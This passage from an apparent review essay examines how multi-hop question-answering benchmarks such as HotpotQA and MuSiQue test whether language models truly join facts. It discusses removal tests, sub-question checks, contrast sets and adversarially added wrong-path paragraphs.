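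The formula assumes that wrong paths do not affect the questions where the system reasons. If they do, *r* falls as *k* rises. If the second path lowered *r* from 0.6 to 0.5, accuracy would be 0.67 instead of 0.73. So if accuracy falls more steeply than the formula predicts, this suggests that the wrong paths interfere with reasoning as well as attracting guesses.

Bhuiya and colleagues tested GPT-4 with one and with two wrong paths, so their results can be used to check the formula. GPT-4 kept 92% of its original F1 when one wrong path was added to the questions, and 85% when two were added. The first figure gives an *r* of about 0.83, from which the formula predicts 89% for two paths, so the actual fall was steeper. The scores of GPT-3.5 and the three open models in the study also fell faster than the formula predicts, although some of the invented paragraphs in their tests didn't form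 complete paths.

This looks like interference, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4 answered only 250 questions in all, the questions with one path were not the same as those with two, and F1 gives partial credit that the formula doesn't account for. The scores could also come from guesses that aren't random. A system with an *r* of zero that was eleven times as likely to pick the true path as any given wrong one would be right 11 times in 12 with one wrong path and 11 times in 13 with two. Those rates, 0.92 and 0.85, match GPT-4's scores. Such a system must be responding to something that distinguishes the true path, perhaps by checking the details unreliably. Two scores are therefore not enough to tell whether wrong paths disrupt GPT-4's competence or whether that competence was only ever partial.

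### Interference without reasoning

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, show that similar items can lower a score even when a task needs almost no reasoning. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the last value of each, so the models only had to find the most recent entry. As Wang and Sun raised the number of updates per category from 3 to 400, accuracy fell steadily, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. Accuracy still fell when they kept the text length constant, and telling the models to ignore the earlier entries helped very little. People also experience this interference, but its effect on them largely levels off.

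If earlier entries in a list can prevent a model from reporting the last one, the model could presumably lose a chain of facts in the same way. A drop in performance on wrong-path questions would then be partly due to interference, an auxiliary factor that can hide competence. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports more direct evidence. On problems with many steps, some components of the models it examined favoured the correct next step, but others overrode them. Removing the overriding components could restore the correct answer.

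How far interference excuses a model's errors depends on how much interference there is. In Wang and Sun's experiment, the medium and large models had perfect accuracy at three updates for each of the 46 categories, and made errors only as the number of competing values grew. One or two wrong paths are few by comparison, so it is hard to attribute a large drop in a large model's accuracy to the same effect. That explanation is more plausible for small models, whose accuracy fell fastest. The comparison is rough, because a paragraph about a former Chicago detective resembles its rival much more closely than "Pollock" resembles "Basquiat", and its position gives no clue to whether it is the right one.

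On Tao and colleagues' questions, between 64% and 70% of three current models' wrong answers were exactly the answers at the end of a planned wrong path, so the models were not just confused by harder text. But the wrong answers alone don't show whether the models reason, because a system that guesses between paths would make the same mistakes as one that reasons and gets overridden.

Defenders of the argument can point out that the drops in Bhuiya and colleagues' study largely persisted with more explicit instructions and a vote over several attempts. Such help ought to reduce passing lapses, but it would not reduce interference of the kind Wang and Sun describe, because their models also did not follow instructions. A large drop therefore shows only that the model doesn't reliably join facts when a rival path is present. Evidence from outside the test is needed to show whether it was joining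 them on the ordinary questions.

### Debates and conflicting documents

For some purposes the cause of the drop hardly matters. Bhuiya and colleagues mention models that evaluate or summarise a debate in which both sides give plausible arguments but only one is right. Developers also use models to judge other models' answers, which may be very similar and on the same topic. The user needs to know how often the judge picks an answer with a wrong detail.

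This case for edge-case tests avoids the disputes over competence, but it assumes that the test resembles the use, which is only partly true. Bhuiya and colleagues took care that their wrong paths did not contradict the gold paragraphs, whereas the two sides of a debate routinely contradict each other. When documents conflict, the best way to summarize them is often to report both versions and say which has better support, but a HotpotQA question accepts only one short answer. Also, a test that puts a wrong path in every question measures how a model performs when one is present, and a user whose documents seldom conflict would see far fewer errors.

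### Why a pass proves little

A success on an edge-case test shows even less than a failure does. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) explains why for a related kind of test. A *contrast set* is a group of test items that differ slightly from an original item, typically in ways that change the right answer. One of the paper's originals is a true sentence about two dogs in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. A model is *consistent* on a set if it gets the original and every variant right.

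Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. On DROP, a reading test with questions about numbers, a strong model of the time scored 79.9 F1 on the original test and 54.2 on the variants, and it answered every question correctly in only 39% of the sets. To check that the variants weren't simply harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, each answering questions that someone else had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

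They also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer on a variant shows that the model's rule for the task differs from the correct one. Right answers can't confirm that the two rules match, because nobody can write every variant and the model may fail on one that wasn't tested. The same limit applies to other tests that alter the input. Bhuiya and colleagues apply this point to an older test, which added paragraphs that shared words with the question. Llama-2 did no worse with these paragraphs added, and the researchers concluded that word overlap was the wrong way to mislead such models, not that the models could reason.

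The test by Tao and colleagues has the same limit. They gave 300 of its questions, each with one wrong path, to three models from 2026, which answered 87% to 88% correctly. The formula would put *r* at about 0.75. But when they removed a gold paragraph, so that one of the two facts was missing from the text, the models still got about half of their previously right answers. The models may have joined the facts when both were available, but they clearly had another way to reach many of the answers. A wrong path is no more likely to change a remembered answer than a reasoned one, and the formula counts both in *r*.

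Models may also be able to pass by using writing style as a cue. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since a language model's writing can have a style that other models recognise. The invented paragraphs about the hockey team mention "thrilling playoff games" and an arena "known for its state-of-the-art facilities", and Wikipedia does not usually describe rinks in such promotional language. A model could learn to reject paragraphs written this way without comparing "home" with "playoff".

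Contrast sets and wrong paths each catch failures that the other misses. A model that has memorised "1999" passes when a wrong path is added, because the right answer stays the same, but fails on a contrast set, where the answer changes. A tester could combine the two by keeping both films in the text and changing "New York" to "Chicago" in the question, which would make the answer 2003. A model that joins the facts should switch to 2003, while a model that recalls the original answer or has learned to ignore the invented paragraphs would not.

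### Underclaiming

Since a failure is stronger evidence than a success, researchers have a reason to look for failures, and the literature can fill up with them. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that this leads the field to describe its systems as less capable than they are. Bowman considers hype a problem too, but people who see a system work every day will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, including when those researchers warn about actual harms. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems.

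One of Bowman's cases is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, in which the best SQuAD model they studied scored 39 F1 on the main altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bhuiya and colleagues cite Bowman as a reason to test newer models instead of repeating findings about older ones. Two years later, the scores of the 2026 models show that the same advice applies to Bhuiya and colleagues' own results.

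The absolute score on a test set is meaningless as a measure of ability if the set consists only of items a particular model got wrong. If a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can collect enough of them to give it a score of zero, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman adds that someone could build such a set against a careful human, because people often disagree about the right label.

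Jia and Liang's main test partly has this flaw, since it kept whichever sentence hurt each model most, but their version with a random sentence doesn't. Bhuiya and colleagues' test is also less open to this flaw. They designed their wrong paths to mislead, but they generated them by a fixed procedure and discarded items for contradictions, not because a model had answered them correctly. Scores on their questions can therefore be compared with scores on the originals.

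Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. Bowman says the lack of a matching rule for successes is deliberate. Developers try to reproduce successes in the next generation of models but have no such reason to preserve failures, so an old success probably still holds.

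## Tests that take a fact away or ask for each step

Before anyone added wrong paths to multi-hop questions, researchers looked for shortcuts by removing text. If a question needs two facts and a model still answers it correctly with one of them removed, the model can answer it without combining them. In a related test, the text stays the same and the tester asks a separate question for each hop. Researchers developed both tests between 2019 and 2021 for models fine-tuned on HotpotQA, and others have since tried them, or close variants, on newer models.

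### One paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT, an early language model, that could not join facts from different paragraphs because it read each of the ten paragraphs supplied with a HotpotQA question separately. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached 67.1 F1, when the best system on the HotpotQA leaderboard had 69.8.

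One of their examples is a question about the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee, in a paragraph about the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it without finding out what lives in the reserve.

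People can also answer many of these questions with one gold paragraph missing. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions (those with a bridge entity) to graduate students in language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. A different group saw only the eight distractors and the gold paragraph with the answer, and scored 82.1.

To find out why, they sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

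- 27% needed both hops.
- 35% had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, where only one paragraph offered the right type of answer.
- 26% contained a redundant clause. One question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the reader can ignore the shipbuilding.
- 8% needed only one fact to begin with.

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Better distractors could repair the questions in the 35% group, but they can't make a redundant clause necessary. Comparison questions were harder for the one-paragraph model. On those that clearly needed two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, it did little better than chance.

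Min and colleagues tried to fix the weak distractors by choosing paragraphs that their own model mistook for the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1, but recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors of this kind, apparently by relying on other cues.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar result with an even more limited model, which scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random choice. In their example, the question is where the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. The answer sentence, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", repeats so much of the question that a reader can find it without looking up the family. Chen and Durrett note that the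 57% probably overstates the model's success, because some sentences contain several plausible answers. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that also read the paragraphs.

### Answering from each half of the evidence

A model that can't join facts can still score 67 F1, which shows that shortcuts are available but not that other models take them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted a measure that would work for any model. They thought it too subjective to define good joining of facts, so they defined a minimal way of failing at it, *disconnected reasoning*, in which a model uses neither fact to find or interpret the other.

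For a question with two gold paragraphs, f₁ and f₂, let C be the full set of paragraphs and A the reference answer.

1. Remove f₂ and let the model answer from the rest. It gives an answer a₁ with confidence s₁.
2. Put f₂ back, remove f₁, and let the model answer again. It gives a₂ with confidence s₂.
3. Keep a₁ if s₁ is higher than s₂, and otherwise keep a₂.

If the answer with the higher confidence score equals A, the model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning on this question. The model never received f₁ and f₂ together, and picking the higher score doesn't connect them.

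This can easily happen with the Guns N' Roses question. Without the paragraph about *End of Days*, a model can still find 1999 next to the band's name. Without the paragraph about the song, it may choose the film *True Lies* and answer 1994. It meets the condition if it is more confident in 1999 than in 1994.

A set of n facts splits into two non-empty groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 1 for two facts, 3 for three and 7 for four. Trivedi and colleagues count a question as disconnected if the model succeeds under any of these splits.

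The calculation for a whole dataset uses the lower of two numbers for each question: the model's ordinary F1 and its F1 on the split version. A lucky answer on the split version therefore adds nothing to the average if the model failed the original. Subtracting the average of these lower numbers from the model's ordinary score leaves the part credited to joining facts. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 points, leaving 17.5 for joined facts. A much simpler, earlier network had a lower total but got about the same amount from joined facts, so most of the apparent progress between the two was in answering without connecting the facts.

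Two checks support the measurement. Trivedi and colleagues trained a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, and its scores on the original and split questions were nearly identical, as expected for a model that can't combine facts from different paragraphs. They also worried that XLNet might behave oddly because it had never seen a question with a gold paragraph missing, but training it on 1% or 5% of the split questions made little difference.

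The 17.5 points are the part of XLNet's score that disappears when it can't see both facts at once. Trivedi and colleagues describe them as what XLNet achieved by reasoning over several facts, but a model might join the facts whenever it has them and match words only when one is missing, and its answer would still count as disconnected. The graduate students in Min and colleagues' study lost only about 5 of their 87 points without one gold paragraph. That experiment differed in several ways, but the same subtraction would suggest that the students hardly ever join facts. The 17.5 points are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much joining XLNet did. The 54.4 points are good evidence that little of HotpotQA requires connecting the facts.

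Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test would penalise a model for correctly connecting a fact it had already learned in training with the one in the text. This was a minor worry in 2020.

### Is there enough to go on?

Their remedy was to make the model judge whether the text is sufficient. Suppose the paragraph about *End of Days* is missing. A careful reader can see that the band had a song on that film's soundtrack, but that nothing in the text connects the film with a former New York detective. A reader who only matches the band's name has no reason to notice the missing connection.

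In the *sufficiency test*, each question comes in three versions. Two each lack one gold paragraph, and the model should label them insufficient. The third has both gold paragraphs but lacks one distractor, so that the model can't tell the versions apart by length. A model gets credit for its answer only if it labels all three versions correctly, so one that always gives the same label scores zero.

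A model could still cheat by checking for each fact separately. If it finds one paragraph about a detective film and another about a Guns N' Roses promo, it can label the text "sufficient" without checking that they concern the same film. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to exploit this kind of strategy, it reached 40.7 F1, compared with 59.8 on ordinary HotpotQA, so the sufficiency test reduced the problem without removing it. The test also deals better with remembered facts, because a model that has memorized who plays the detective in *End of Days* must still check whether the text mentions it.

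### Questions built from single steps

HotpotQA's workers wrote whole questions and hoped that both hops would be necessary. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) instead built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions, combining only those in which one hop depended on the answer to another.

Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets through a chain of k hops with probability at most pᵏ. Suppose it can also skip to the last hop and answer that alone correctly with probability r. If p is 0.9, working through every hop succeeds 81% of the time on two-hop questions but only 66% on four-hop questions. If r is 0.7, the model does better on the four-hop questions by skipping to the last hop. A good dataset therefore needs r to be smaller than pᵏ.

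Trivedi et al. (2022) built the MuSiQue dataset by joining single-hop questions. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To check that the second hop depended on the first, they hid the name and gave a trained model "Who succeeded ___?" with the relevant paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find Pohamba, they discarded the pair. They also discarded first hops that a model could answer with no text. Only 26.5% of the candidate second hops passed. Crowd workers then turned the remaining chains into about 25,000 natural questions of two to four hops.

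Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, compared with ten in HotpotQA. The distractors are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so they look like text that contains an answer. The team also made sure that no single-hop question, answer or paragraph appeared in both the training set and the sets used for testing.

| F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
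| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |

The shortcuts became about half as effective, while people's scores fell by 6.5 points. Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset without some of these precautions. Without the check for dependent hops, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2. When they split the questions randomly into training and test sets, overlap between the sets alone raised its score to 85.1.

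They then paired every question with a copy that lacked the paragraphs that answer one of its hops. A model had to recognise which version it could answer, much as in the sufficiency test. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 F1 on these pairs.

Like any filter built on particular models, this one may let through questions that a later model can answer with a hop missing.

### Asking for each hop separately

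The tests so far change the paragraphs the model can read, but Tang and colleagues kept the paragraphs the same and split the question. They used a program to divide each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions, one for each hop, and checked the results by hand. Then they asked three fine-tuned models each full question and its two sub-questions. The second sub-question already names the bridge entity, so it should be easier than the full question.

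Under exact match, the models got at least one sub-question wrong in 50% to 60% of the cases where they answered the full question correctly. Because exact match rejects harmless differences in wording, Tang and colleagues also used a looser rule, which accepts an answer with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one string contains the other. Under that rule, the range was 38% to 49%.

Their counts also allow a more direct check on whether the models used the first hop. If a model finds the film in order to find the year, it should name the film correctly much more often on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Under the looser rule, the three models answered the first sub-question correctly on 68% to 73% of the full questions they got right and 56% to 66% of those they got wrong, a difference of only 7 to 11 points for each model. In the failed cases generally, Tang and colleagues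 saw signs of the word matching they suspected in the Guns N' Roses example.

Bhuiya and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-13B, prompting it with a few examples instead of fine-tuning it. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 score was above 0.5.

| Share of all questions | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full question and both parts right | 36% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
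| Full question right, a part wrong | 35% | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| Full question wrong, both parts right | 4% | 4% | 5% | 25% |
| Right answers that came with a failed part | 49% | 38% | 39% | 21% |

Bhuiya and colleagues compare Llama-2's result, about 20% of right answers, with "close to 50%" for the older models. That older figure comes from exact match, and the range of 38% to 49% is the fairer comparison. Llama-2 still does much better, although its slightly more lenient scoring may explain part of the remaining difference.

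They take the 20% as a sign that Llama-2 uses some kind of shortcut, but it could also be noise. Suppose a model always joins the facts properly on the full question but gets one in ten of the separate sub-questions wrong for unrelated reasons, such as awkward wording. Then it would miss at least one of the two sub-questions in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the cases where it answers the full question correctly. For noise to explain the older models' results, they would have to get 21% to 29% of their sub-questions wrong. That is harder to believe, because the sub-questions are simple and the models are given the relevant paragraphs, though these models had trained only on longer questions.

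Llama-2's other, more striking failure was that on a quarter of all questions it answered both parts correctly but the full question wrongly. That is 38% of the questions on which it had both parts right, against 8% to 10% for the older models. (When a model answers from memory, researchers call this share the *compositionality gap*.) Wordy answers are not the main cause, because extra words can't lower recall, and recall was 0.51 on full questions but almost 0.79 and 0.78 on the parts. More likely, Llama-2 often had trouble working out what to look up first, or holding on to it. The older models may have avoided this failure partly because they had learned shortcuts that worked on full questions. By this measure, a model that skips the first hop can look better at combining facts than one that tries both hops.

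Current models are very good at identifying how the steps of a question depend on each other. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) gave nine models the sub-questions of 2,417 MuSiQue questions. The models had to answer each sub-question, cite the paragraphs they used, and state which steps depended on which. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash achieved F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on the dependencies. Their answers to the steps scored much lower, at 0.47, 0.70 and 0.67.

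GPT-5's answer score is probably low because it words its answers differently from the reference, so the score doesn't establish that GPT-5 fails half the steps. GPT-5 scored 0.85 for citing the right paragraphs, yet its answer score was below that of Llama-3.1-70B, a much older model. The scores are also averages over steps, so they don't show how often a right final answer came with a failed step. Liu and colleagues note that they assess the steps a model writes down, not its hidden reasoning.

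Another variant needs no reference answers. *Operadic consistency* (2026) compares a model's direct answer to a MuSiQue question with the answer it reaches through the sub-questions. One question was about a game based on the show that features Steven the Sword Fighter. When asked to name the show, the model answered "Sixteenth episode". Its two final answers disagreed, and both were wrong. Answers can also agree and still be marked wrong. On another question, both routes led to "Coastal mountains" when the reference was "the Coast Range", though a more lenient scorer might accept that answer. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) makes a similar comparison closed-book, with models that include GPT-5.1. Each hop is a separate query that doesn't include the original question. According to the paper's full title, this doesn't fix gaps in knowledge but helps models say "I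 don't know".

### Missing facts and remembered ones

Bhuiya and colleagues also gave Llama-2-13B HotpotQA questions without the gold paragraph that supplies the bridge. It scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on questions with all their paragraphs. The comparison is approximate because the two sets differed in size (5,000 and 4,174 questions), but the model evidently kept more than half of its score. They conclude that the model readily exploits shortcuts in HotpotQA, much as its fine-tuned predecessors did.

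Llama-2 may instead have remembered the missing fact, or the answer itself. It had trained on far more text than XLNet, and the worry that Trivedi and colleagues raised in 2020 applies fully to it. If it knew from training that the reserve protects bonobos, it could have made the first hop from memory and the second from the text, which would still be multi-hop reasoning. We can't tell from the score of 44.2 whether it did this or picked the only animal.

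Tao and colleagues also ran their removal test on ordinary multi-hop questions, with the same three models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They removed one needed fact at a time, and as a control they removed background text of similar length.

| Average accuracy | All text | One fact removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% |
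| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% |

Removing the facts lowers the models' accuracy and removing background doesn't, so the models do use the facts, but they seldom depend on them. For the questions each model had answered correctly, Tao and colleagues calculated how often removing a fact made its answer wrong. If one of two removals did so, the question counted as one half. The average was 16.6% for HotpotQA and 27.4% for MuSiQue. So even on MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues built to prevent models from answering without all the facts, the answer stayed right after nearly three quarters of the removals.

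Memory explains much of why models still answer correctly after a needed fact is removed. On a sample of 73 MuSiQue questions, removing a fact eliminated 23% of right answers. After Tao and colleagues rewrote the needed facts with invented names, so that the models could not have remembered them, removals eliminated 58%. The rewriting also split some facts into several pieces, so not all of the increase is due to memory. The models still gave the other 42% of right answers, which suggests that the text also still contained shortcuts, such as a single candidate of the right type. Adding wrong paths, which gave the models other candidates, raised the share of right answers eliminated to 91%.

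Tao and colleagues add that their measure shows whether a model still answers correctly after a fact is removed, not whether it used the fact when it was there. The students who scored 82 without a gold paragraph illustrate the difference. Developers can also train models to depend on the facts they are given. In *MAVEN*, Gao and Marttinen (2026) reward a model for linking two pieces of evidence that are more useful together than separately.

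Text can lack a needed fact even when no one has removed it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the text supplied with a question was enough to answer it, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of a test sample. When the text was insufficient, leading models at the time still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some right answers remained even after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without the text. Gemini also judged the text insufficient for 55% of their MuSiQue sample, although these were supposed to be the answerable questions. Either Gemini was too strict or MuSiQue's gold paragraphs often omit needed information. If the paragraphs do omit it, a removal test on MuSiQue starts from questions that already required some outside knowledge or guesswork.

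The sufficiency test should avoid the problem of memory, but current models complicate it because they tend to answer when they should decline. Joren and colleagues found that with insufficient text, models gave wrong answers more often than they declined, especially on multi-hop questions. According to *AbstentionBench* (2025), training models to reason makes this worse. Such models often express doubt in their written steps but then give a definite answer. In *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), three leading models received linguistic puzzles with one necessary example removed and an instruction to abstain if the material was insufficient. They almost never abstained, and their scores fell only slightly.

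A model that writes "the text doesn't say which film" and then answers 1999 has detected the missing link. A test that counts only refusals would fail it along with a model that detected nothing. The tendency to answer is an auxiliary factor, and instructions can reduce it. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt that described when not to answer helped the models. Trivedi and colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by training XLNet to output a separate label for whether the text was sufficient. With a prompted model, a tester could ask whether the text is sufficient before asking for the answer.

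## Tests that add a plausible wrong path

Testers can remove a paragraph to see whether a model can do without one of the facts, or they can keep all the facts and add a paragraph to see whether the model can tell the right fact from a similar wrong one. The earliest paragraphs added to HotpotQA were altered copies of gold paragraphs. They misled the fine-tuned models of 2019 but not later prompted models, whereas adding complete wrong paths lowered the scores of both.

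### Altered copies of the gold paragraphs

One HotpotQA question asks what the IFFHS, a body that keeps football statistics, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The reader should identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find that he was voted the "World's Best Goalkeeper". But none of the distractor paragraphs describes another IFFHS vote, so a reader can find the answer by searching for "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal (2019) found such a shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*.

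They blocked the shortcut by making it lead to two possible answers. Their program, AddDoc, copies the gold paragraph that contains the answer, then changes the answer and the name of the paragraph's subject. In one example, the question is where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. In the copy, AddDoc replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi". To avoid placing the same company in two cities, it also replaces the company's name with the title of a random article. The copy now describes an Indian IT company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", with headquarters in Delhi. A model that looks for a city near the word "headquartered" finds two, and needs the paragraph about Warrier to choose between them.

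The random title would normally appear nowhere else in the text, so a model could have learned to ignore any paragraph whose title was not mentioned elsewhere. To prevent this, Jiang and Bansal added another paragraph for each copy that mentions the same title.

They added four copies of each gold paragraph that contained the answer. A model fine-tuned on HotpotQA fell from 42.3 to 26.7 EM. When a right answer became wrong, the new answer overlapped with one of the copies 96.3% of the time. They checked 50 of the altered questions by hand and found no contradictions.

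The same network improved to 37.7 when its training included altered questions. It reached 44.7, almost its score on ordinary questions, when it was also trained to mark the sentences that held the evidence. It may have learned to connect the paragraphs, or only to recognize the copies.

Adding a paragraph cannot make a question test multi-hop reasoning if one fact is enough to answer it. For example, a model can answer "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's debut as a director?" from a single sentence about *The Babadook* that names both Kent and the producers.

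Bhuiya and colleagues later gave 2,000 of the AddDoc questions to three prompted models. Llama-2-13B's F1 score rose from 50.3 without the copies to 51.7 with them. Llama-2-70B's rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B's stayed at 58.0.

They attribute this to the copies being isolated. Nothing in the text links the Valencia company to Warrier, so a model that follows links will ignore it. If that is right, the prompted models were already doing more than matching words. But the copies also contain oddities that a model could detect using general knowledge. The copy presents the Valencia Street Circuit, a motor-racing track, as a company, and it puts Delhi in Maharashtra, the state that contains Mumbai. Llama-2 may also have used memorized information about where Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters. Testing whether these models join facts carefully requires false paragraphs that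 make sense and link together into a path to a wrong answer.

### Building a wrong path

Bhuiya and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about video games. It asks who created the 2003 remake of a vehicular combat game with an overhead view, which Bally Midway developed in 1983. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes created a remake of it called *Highway Pursuit*. The method goes as follows:

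1. Split the question into one sub-question per hop. They reused the sub-questions that Tang and colleagues had checked by hand.
2. Find what each sub-question asks for, such as "which game" or "what year", and leave it alone. A program does this by analysing the grammar around the question word.
3. Find a detail to change. The program looks for words that modify the other nouns, such as adjectives, numbers and names. It doesn't change the nouns themselves, because this often turns the question into nonsense. In the *Spy Hunter* question, the changed detail is the developer.
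4. Choose a replacement. For a name, GPT-4 supplies another of the same type, here Atari Corporation for Bally Midway. For an ordinary word, an older language model proposes ten words that would fit the gap, and a filter discards those that are too close in meaning or make the sentence improbable.
5. Write the paragraphs. GPT-4 receives the altered sub-questions, with the bridge entity blanked out of the second. It invents an answer to the first (a game called *Road Blaster*) and writes a paragraph around it. Then it fills the blank with that answer, invents an answer to the second sub-question (Jonathan Fields) and writes another paragraph.

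GPT-4 writes the paragraphs from a prompt that requires 75 to 100 words each, in the neutral tone of Wikipedia, without contradicting the gold paragraphs or referring to anything real. The two paragraphs replace two of the eight distractors, and the model being tested gets the original question. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes" before the change and "Jonathan Fields" after it, misled by the paragraphs it had generated.

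That answer is wrong, because Atari is not Bally Midway, but it is less clear how GPT-4 reached it. The real paragraph introduces *Highway Pursuit* as "a computer game remake of Spy Hunter", whereas the invented one starts with "The 2003 remake of Road Blaster", which is closer to the wording of the question. A model that searched for "2003 remake" could find Jonathan Fields without making the first hop. GPT-4 may have followed the wrong path from the start, or it may have gone straight to the final answer through the sort of match that Jiang and Bansal had exploited. GPT-4's memory could also have made the false path look more credible, because Atari Games released a vehicular combat game called *RoadBlasters* in 1987.

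The question about the Lewiston Maineiacs' arena, in which "home" became "playoff", has a different weakness, because the team could have had two home arenas. The real arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, is still the best answer, but only because it alone is described with the question's exact words, "home games". Matching words would therefore work well here, while reasoning about how playoffs work would make the answer less certain. The *Spy Hunter* question doesn't have this problem, because nobody could mistake a game by one developer for a game by the other.

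### Could people still answer?

Bhuiya and colleagues made 547 items by changing a name and 132 by changing an ordinary word. They found no contradictions in the 100 name-change items they inspected, but had to discard 13 of the ordinary-word items. The invented paragraphs averaged 81 words and the originals 96, so longer paragraphs can't explain a fall in scores.

They also ran a user study with five people, all with at least a college education, who answered the same 49 questions. For each question the participants saw the relevant sentences from the gold paragraphs and from the invented ones, and picked from four or five options. Bhuiya and colleagues give three results:

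- The average participant was right 70.6% of the time.
- When they pooled the participants' answers by a kind of majority vote, the group scored 84.6%.
- For 95.9% of the questions, at least one of the five people was right.

The paper's main text describes people as having "no difficulty", which overstates how well they did. The average participant got more than a quarter of the questions wrong in an easier format than the models faced. Some of those errors come from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if the participant also reported a contradiction. In five questions, two of the five participants reported a contradiction, and the researchers agreed in only one case. Participants also said finding the answer was "a bit tricky" at times.

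The 95.9% figure is the least informative, because if five people guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 67% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁵).

The participants never answered the questions without the invented sentences, so the study can't show how much a wrong path lowers people's scores or compare that drop with the models'. GPT-4, reading ten paragraphs without answer options, scored 79.9 F1 with one wrong path and 77.0 with two. Those scores aren't on the same scale as the participants' 70.6%, but they give no reason to think that GPT-4 did worse than the average participant.

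### Linked and unlinked paragraphs

GPT-4 was the most robust model in the study. GPT-3.5's score fell the most, from 77.2 to 52.7 F1. To find out what caused the drops, Bhuiya and colleagues varied the invented paragraphs. Some sets were linked, as in the *Spy Hunter* example. In unlinked sets, the paragraphs came from different invented pairs, so one might describe *Road Blaster* and another the remake of some other game. Another set imitated only the second hop, so each paragraph contained a rival answer but no rival bridge entity.

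| F1 | Original | With invented paragraphs | Drop, linked | Drop, unlinked | Drop, second hop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Longformer (fine-tuned) | 82.1 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

The performance of the three open prompted models fell more when the paragraphs were linked, so these models must respond to connections between paragraphs. Links would make no difference to a model that only compared each paragraph with the question, because each paragraph resembles the question just as much without its partner. This complicates the usual interpretation of the test, because a model that follows a false chain further than a broken one is doing some of the joining that the test is meant to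 detect, but without checking every detail.

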